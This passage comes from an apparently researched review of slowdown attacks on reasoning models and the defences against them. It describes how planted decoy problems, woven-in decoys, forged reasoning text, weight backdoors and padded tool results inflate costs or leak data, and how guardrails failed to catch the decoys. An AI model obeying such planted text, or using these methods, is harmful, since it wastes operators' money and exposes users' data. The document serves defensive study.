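The sample had only six problems, so o3-mini's apparent decline after a warning could be due to chance. DeepSeek-R1's results suggest that a general warning is less effective than starting the model's answer with text that rejects the earlier result. Similarly, a phrase works better in the reasoning trace than in the prompt.

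In separate arithmetic tests, the fewer digits the researchers changed, the less likely models were to notice the tampering. Recalculating a 15-digit product is laborious, and an answer with one wrong digit still looks plausible.

Removing the re-checks from the altered reasoning also made the models less likely to accept its result. A verification step may make a trace look more trustworthy, even if the number after it is wrong. Reflection words can therefore lead a model to keep an error when it takes them as evidence that the work has already been checked.

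Late changes mattered much less in Scalena and colleagues' experiment on gpt-oss-20b, where the earlier reasoning still supported the original answer. Cui, Hooi and colleagues, by contrast, changed the result itself and used calculations that are hard to repeat. Text near the end of a trace seems to matter most when it supplies the only complete statement of the answer. Cui, Hooi and colleagues tested very few problems, on models from early 2025, so it is unclear how often newer models would make the same mistake.

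## Defences and what they cost

A defence against slowdown attacks can act on the text a model reads, the sampling of each token, the model's weights or the service around it. Only a hard limit on tokens or spending guarantees a maximum cost, but it also stops legitimate long tasks. Other defences reduce the cost that many attacks impose, but they let some through and often make ordinary answers worse.

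### Screening the text a model reads

OverThink hides a decoy problem in a document, so one defence is to remove the decoy before the model sees it. Kumar and colleagues tested three programs that screen prompts for attacks, known as guardrails, but Lakera, GA Guard and Llama Guard all failed to flag the decoy. Guardrails mostly look for harmful requests and strange strings of characters, whereas a decoy is an ordinary mathematics problem.

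The team then had GPT-4o filter each document down to what was relevant to the user's question. In a separate test, a model paraphrased the document instead. They tried both defences on MuSR story problems with two kinds of decoy. One was generic, so an attacker could paste it into any document, and the other was written to fit the particular text.

| Defence | Decoy | Reasoning tokens | Accuracy | Answers kept to the user's question |
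|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 540 | 60% | 100% |
| None | Generic | 3,710 | 100% | 100% |
| Filtering | Generic | 3,030 | 0% | 0% |
| Filtering | Woven in | 450 | 30% | 100% |
| Paraphrasing | Generic | 250 | 50% | 100% |
| Paraphrasing | Woven in | 820 | 40% | 100% |

Filtering made the results worse with the generic decoy. The answers were entirely about the decoy, so the filter had apparently kept it and removed the story. Generic decoys often include a claim that the user's question depends on them, which may explain the filter's error.

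Woven-in decoys are hard to filter because the attacker ties them to facts the model needs. In an article about Mars, for example, the planted text says that simulations are critical to a successful landing, and that anyone without access to one can get its output by solving a "landing simulation" problem. A filter that removes such passages can also remove useful facts. Filtering brought reasoning back to its normal length, which stopped the wasted computation, but accuracy fell from 60% to 30% (the paper's text gives 40%).

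Paraphrasing did better but lowered accuracy by 10 to 20 points. All these figures are uncertain. Every accuracy is a multiple of ten, which suggests about ten questions per test, and a decoy is unlikely to have raised accuracy from 60% to 100%. The team also doesn't report results for the woven-in decoy on these stories without a defence, so the reduction in tokens is unknown.

Paraphrasing also uses tokens. The Wikipedia pages in the FreshQA tests averaged about 7,000 tokens, roughly as many as the generic decoy made o1 use for reasoning. An operator who paraphrased every such page with an equally expensive model would pay about as much as a victim of the attack, even when nobody was attacking.

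A less demanding precaution is to strip special tokens, such as a forged end marker, from untrusted text. *I Think, Therefore I Attack* (2026) examined this defence against planted text that imitates an agent's reasoning to make it leak data. The markers could strengthen the attack, even on a model that no longer used them. But the attack also worked without markers, and removing them sometimes moved the leaked data into the reasoning trace instead of preventing the leak. The paper recommends detecting any text that reads like reasoning and treating it as hostile. Such a detector might also reject legitimate documents, such as textbooks with worked solutions.

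### What a token limit saves

A token limit works even if nobody recognises the attack. In their September 2026 survey, *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses*, Gu, Gao and colleagues conclude that only hard limits enforced while the model runs guarantee a maximum. Even an attacker who has learned to evade a detector cannot change a limit that the operator's software enforces.

One of OverThink's sample questions shows how much money a limit on reasoning could save. A user asks what year the first human landed on Mars, and the application retrieves a Wikipedia article. The model spent 384 reasoning tokens on the original article and 10,624 on a version with a generic decoy. Providers charge for reasoning at their output rate. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* page lists $40 per million output tokens for that model. At that rate, the reasoning would cost 1.5 cents without the attack and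 42.5 cents with it. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists $50 for that model, and OpenAI charges $10 for GPT-6 Sol.

| Model | 384 tokens | 10,624 tokens | Capped at 4,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $0.015 | $0.425 | $0.160 |
| GPT-6 Astra | $0.019 | $0.531 | $0.200 |
| GPT-6 Sol | $0.004 | $0.106 | $0.040 |

These models might write different numbers of tokens on the same question, so the table shows only what a given number of tokens costs. A cap of 4,000 tokens cuts the bill under attack by 62%, but leaves it more than ten times as high as normal. The generic decoy tells the model to solve the puzzle before using the article, so the model might still be working on the puzzle at token 4,000. A customer who sets a simple output limit would then pay 16 cents and get no answer. Budget forcing would at least produce an answer, though perhaps before the model had considered the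 question. Kumar and colleagues did not test a cap.

The saving from the cap also depends on how often attacks occur. If one question in a hundred contains the decoy, reasoning for 1,000 questions on Claude Fable 5.2 costs $19.46 without the cap and $16.81 with it. If all 1,000 questions are about the same poisoned page, the cap reduces the bill from $425 to $160.

The cap harms honest users who ask hard questions. Olympiad problems averaged more than 6,000 reasoning tokens on each of the three models in OverThink's decoy comparison, so a 4,000-token cap would cut off a typical attempt. Zavidnyi and colleagues' small Qwen model solved hardly any AIME problems within that limit. The same cap would rarely affect easier questions, such as those in MMLU-Pro, where Qwen3-14B's traces were usually much shorter. An application that answers questions about web pages can therefore use a much lower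 cap than a mathematics assistant.

Choosing a lower effort level is a weaker alternative. Under attack, o1 averaged 4,940 reasoning tokens at low effort, about half the 10,180 it averaged at high effort. This was despite the attack multiplying token use slightly more at low effort, by about 14 times compared with 12.6. Kumar and colleagues suggest choosing the effort level from the user's question alone, so that a planted document cannot raise it.

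### Early stopping and banned words

Early-stopping methods end a trace when the model seems to have finished, so an attacker can try to prevent that, perhaps with a contradiction that the model cannot resolve, which might keep its answer from settling. PD³F, a method designed to defend against attacks, schedules suspicious requests separately and raises the probability of ending a long response. Gu and colleagues report that it increased a service's capacity under attack by up to 500%. But *Chatter Attack* (2026) tested its own attack against PD³F and two prompts for brevity, and replies remained significantly longer than normal under all three defences.

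Banning reflection words, as NoWait does, would directly oppose an attack such as Deadlock that raises their probability. It would probably do less against a decoy, because models can re-check a real problem without using the banned words. The ban can also reduce accuracy even without an attack.

### RADAR and the model's attention

A better defence would stop wasteful reasoning and leave useful re-checks alone. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Reasoning Goes Astray*, attempt this with RADAR, a method published in September. It classifies a trace while the model is still writing, using four reasoning states:

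- **Direct answering:** the model reaches an answer without re-checking anything.
- **Effective reflection:** it makes one to five re-checks, which contribute to the solution.
- **Excessive reflection:** it makes more than five re-checks and continues after it has a complete answer, adding little that is new.
- **Persistent looping:** it repeats the same text until it reaches the token limit.

RADAR reads two patterns in the model's attention. Prompt attention share measures how much of the current token's attention goes to the prompt instead of the text generated so far. Cross-context token similarity compares the attention that the same words receive in those two places:

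$$\text{CTS} = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{l=1}^{L}\left[1 - \frac{1}{2}\sum_{v}\left|q_P^{(l)}(v) - q_G^{(l)}(v)\right|\right]$$

The average runs over the model's $L$ layers, and $v$ ranges over the tokens that appear in both the prompt and the generated text. $q_P(v)$ is the token's share of the attention on the prompt, and $q_G(v)$ is its share of the attention on the generated text. If "apples" receives 10% of the attention on the prompt but 60% of the attention on the generated text, the token lowers the score by 0.25.

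In a 14B distilled model, the similarity score averaged 0.81 for direct answers and 0.71 for effective reflection, but 0.39 for loops and 0.12 for excessive reflection. Loops in GLM-4.7-Flash, however, scored 0.75, close to normal, so the classifier also uses the trend in prompt attention and the length of the text. It is unclear what that trend means, because the paper describes the measure as the prompt's share of attention, while its formula adds up attention on the generated text.

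RADAR checks the trace at 256 tokens and again each time the total length doubles. If the estimated probability of excessive reflection or looping is above 50%, it adjusts the attention in some layers until the reasoning ends. This restores the usual balance of attention between the prompt and the generated text, and reduces the attention on tokens that the model is overusing. RADAR does not ban any word or insert an end marker.

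RADAR often gives a warning well before repetition begins. In successful attacks using questions that lack a necessary premise, the combined probability of the two harmful states passed 50% after about 450 tokens on average, while repetition began at about 4,450. At the same 50% threshold, RADAR correctly classified traces as harmful or normal 75% to 91% of the time, depending on the model, so false alarms or missed attacks are fairly common.

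Across five models, RADAR reduced the share of attacked runs that ended in a loop from 37.0% to 27.2%. Accuracy on ordinary questions rose from 67.5% to 71.5%, and only one model lost accuracy, by 0.8 points. This suggests that RADAR leaves most useful reflection intact, but the researchers measured only final answers, not how many useful re-checks survived. The percentages are consistent with 125 questions per model, so changes of a few points could be due to chance.

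They also compared RADAR with other defences on an 8B distilled model:

| Defence | Attacked runs that looped | Accuracy on ordinary questions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 56.0% | 66.4% |
| RADAR | 40.0% | 65.6% |
| AUSteer (adjusts internal activations) | 37.3% | 66.4% |
| Ban on repeating any three tokens in a row | 0.0% | 58.4% |

AUSteer did slightly better than RADAR on both measures. The ban on repetition eliminated loops almost by definition, since a run counted as a loop only if it repeated itself. The comparison does not show whether responses became shorter. The ban also lowered accuracy by eight points, presumably because ordinary solutions need to repeat names and expressions. RADAR requires access to the model's attention, so a provider could use it but a customer of a commercial API could not.

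### Shorter reasoning and tampered weights

Developers can also train a model to reason more briefly. Gu and colleagues cite CoT-Valve, which finds a direction in a model's weights that developers can adjust to control how long it reasons. On the ordinary school maths problems in GSM8K, it shortened reasoning from 741 tokens to 225 and lowered accuracy by less than 0.2 percentage points. However, it doesn't cap the length of reasoning when an attacker has designed a question to prolong it.

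In their March 2026 survey of resource-consumption threats, Zhang and colleagues find that most methods for shortening reasoning aim mainly at efficiency in normal use, not at resisting attackers. Gu and colleagues, in another 2026 survey, add that the methods still need testing against attackers who adapt to them. Evidence from image recognition suggests that such testing matters, since twelve ways of cleaning up images all failed to protect a system from unnecessary computation once attackers took the cleaning into account.

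Training cannot help if someone has already tampered with the weights. An operator can detect a third party's changes by comparing the downloaded file's checksum with the publisher's. Comparing the embedding table with the original release would expose Deadlock's altered entry. Neither check helps against a dishonest publisher, and BadReasoner showed that extra training may not remove a backdoor.

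A token limit outside the model still works in these cases. Gu and colleagues cite an attack that changes bits in a model's weights so that the model does not end its output, but the output still stops at the operator's limit. The limit does not protect against a backdoor that removes reasoning. An operator would need to watch for unusually short traces or falling accuracy to notice that kind of backdoor.

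### Spending limits for agents

A cap on each response does not bound the total bill of an agent, which may call a model dozens of times. The agent's software usually keeps every tool result and sends it again with each later call, so the customer keeps paying for the same text. If the first prompt has $P$ tokens and each result adds $T$, the total input over $N$ calls is

$$NP + \frac{N(N-1)}{2}\,T$$

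With 1,000 tokens for both $P$ and $T$, ten calls process 55,000 input tokens and twenty process 210,000.

*Persistent Billable State* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, September 2026) studies how an attacker could exploit this by controlling the results of a tool that the operator already uses. The tool returns a plausible but padded page and encourages the agent to request the next one. The most expensive attacked session cost $3.40 at list prices, while the most expensive of nine normal sessions cost 2.5 cents.

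List prices can greatly overstate the damage, because providers charge less to reread text they have recently processed and stored. Anthropic charges $8 per million input tokens for Claude Fable 5.2, but $0.20 per million for stored tokens. Input for the twenty calls above would cost $1.68 at the full rate, but about $0.20 if the provider had stored all the repeated text, excluding any storage charge.

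The researchers propose four limits, which the agent's software checks before each new call. These are the middle of their three settings:

| Limit on | Agent stops when |
|---|---|
| Prompt size | Input exceeds 20,000 tokens in a call or 50,000 in a session |
| Growth | The prompt grows by over 10,000 tokens in one step, or by over 2,000 if that is more than three times the first prompt |
| Tool use | It exceeds 5 rounds in a row, 3 calls in a round or 15 calls in total |
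| Cost | The session has cost more than $0.10 |

The limits stopped all 41 recorded attacks that the team replayed, at all three settings. The growth limit usually acted first, so the team also built attack sequences that grew slowly enough to avoid it. The other limits stopped those at a cost of no more than about 10.5 cents each. This is a better test than most defences have had, although it used constructed records instead of an attacker adapting to a live system.

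The same limits also interrupted legitimate tasks. The fixed limit on tool use stopped all 60 that needed 8 to 12 steps. The researchers then applied it only when the prompt was also growing quickly, which prevented those interruptions, but the cost limit still stopped seven tasks. In another test, agents with a fixed $0.10 budget completed 13 of 24 tasks, and nine of the 11 failures came after the agent had passed nine of ten milestones. Agents completed 22 tasks when the software could raise the budget to as much as $0.16 after verified progress, though the larger budget alone might explain the improvement.

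Operators can also reduce how much old tool output the agent keeps in its context. Keeping every tool result in full cost 21% to 36% more on average than deleting or compressing old results. But on tasks that required earlier information, agents whose old results were deleted succeeded in only 2 of 12 attempts with each of two providers. With short factual summaries in place of the old results, agents succeeded in 10 attempts with one provider and 11 with the other.

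Few public projects include such protections. The team audited 95 code repositories for the Model Context Protocol, a standard way to connect agents to tools. Of these, 17 had at least one of the four kinds of limit, one had a limit on cost, and none had all four. The low counts partly reflect which repositories the team examined. Maintainers of the protocol's Python software told them that the application running the agent is responsible for limiting what returns to the model.

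Per-user limits protect a service's other customers, provided an attacker cannot easily open more accounts. Gu and colleagues describe a test on a different kind of system, in which small devices send difficult inputs to a central server. Limits on each source did not stop a flood of fake identities. A shared limit on all unverified users cut the delay for the slowest 1% of ordinary requests from about 1.7 seconds to 85 milliseconds, but the server then refused 52.1% of legitimate unverified requests, up from 2.8%.
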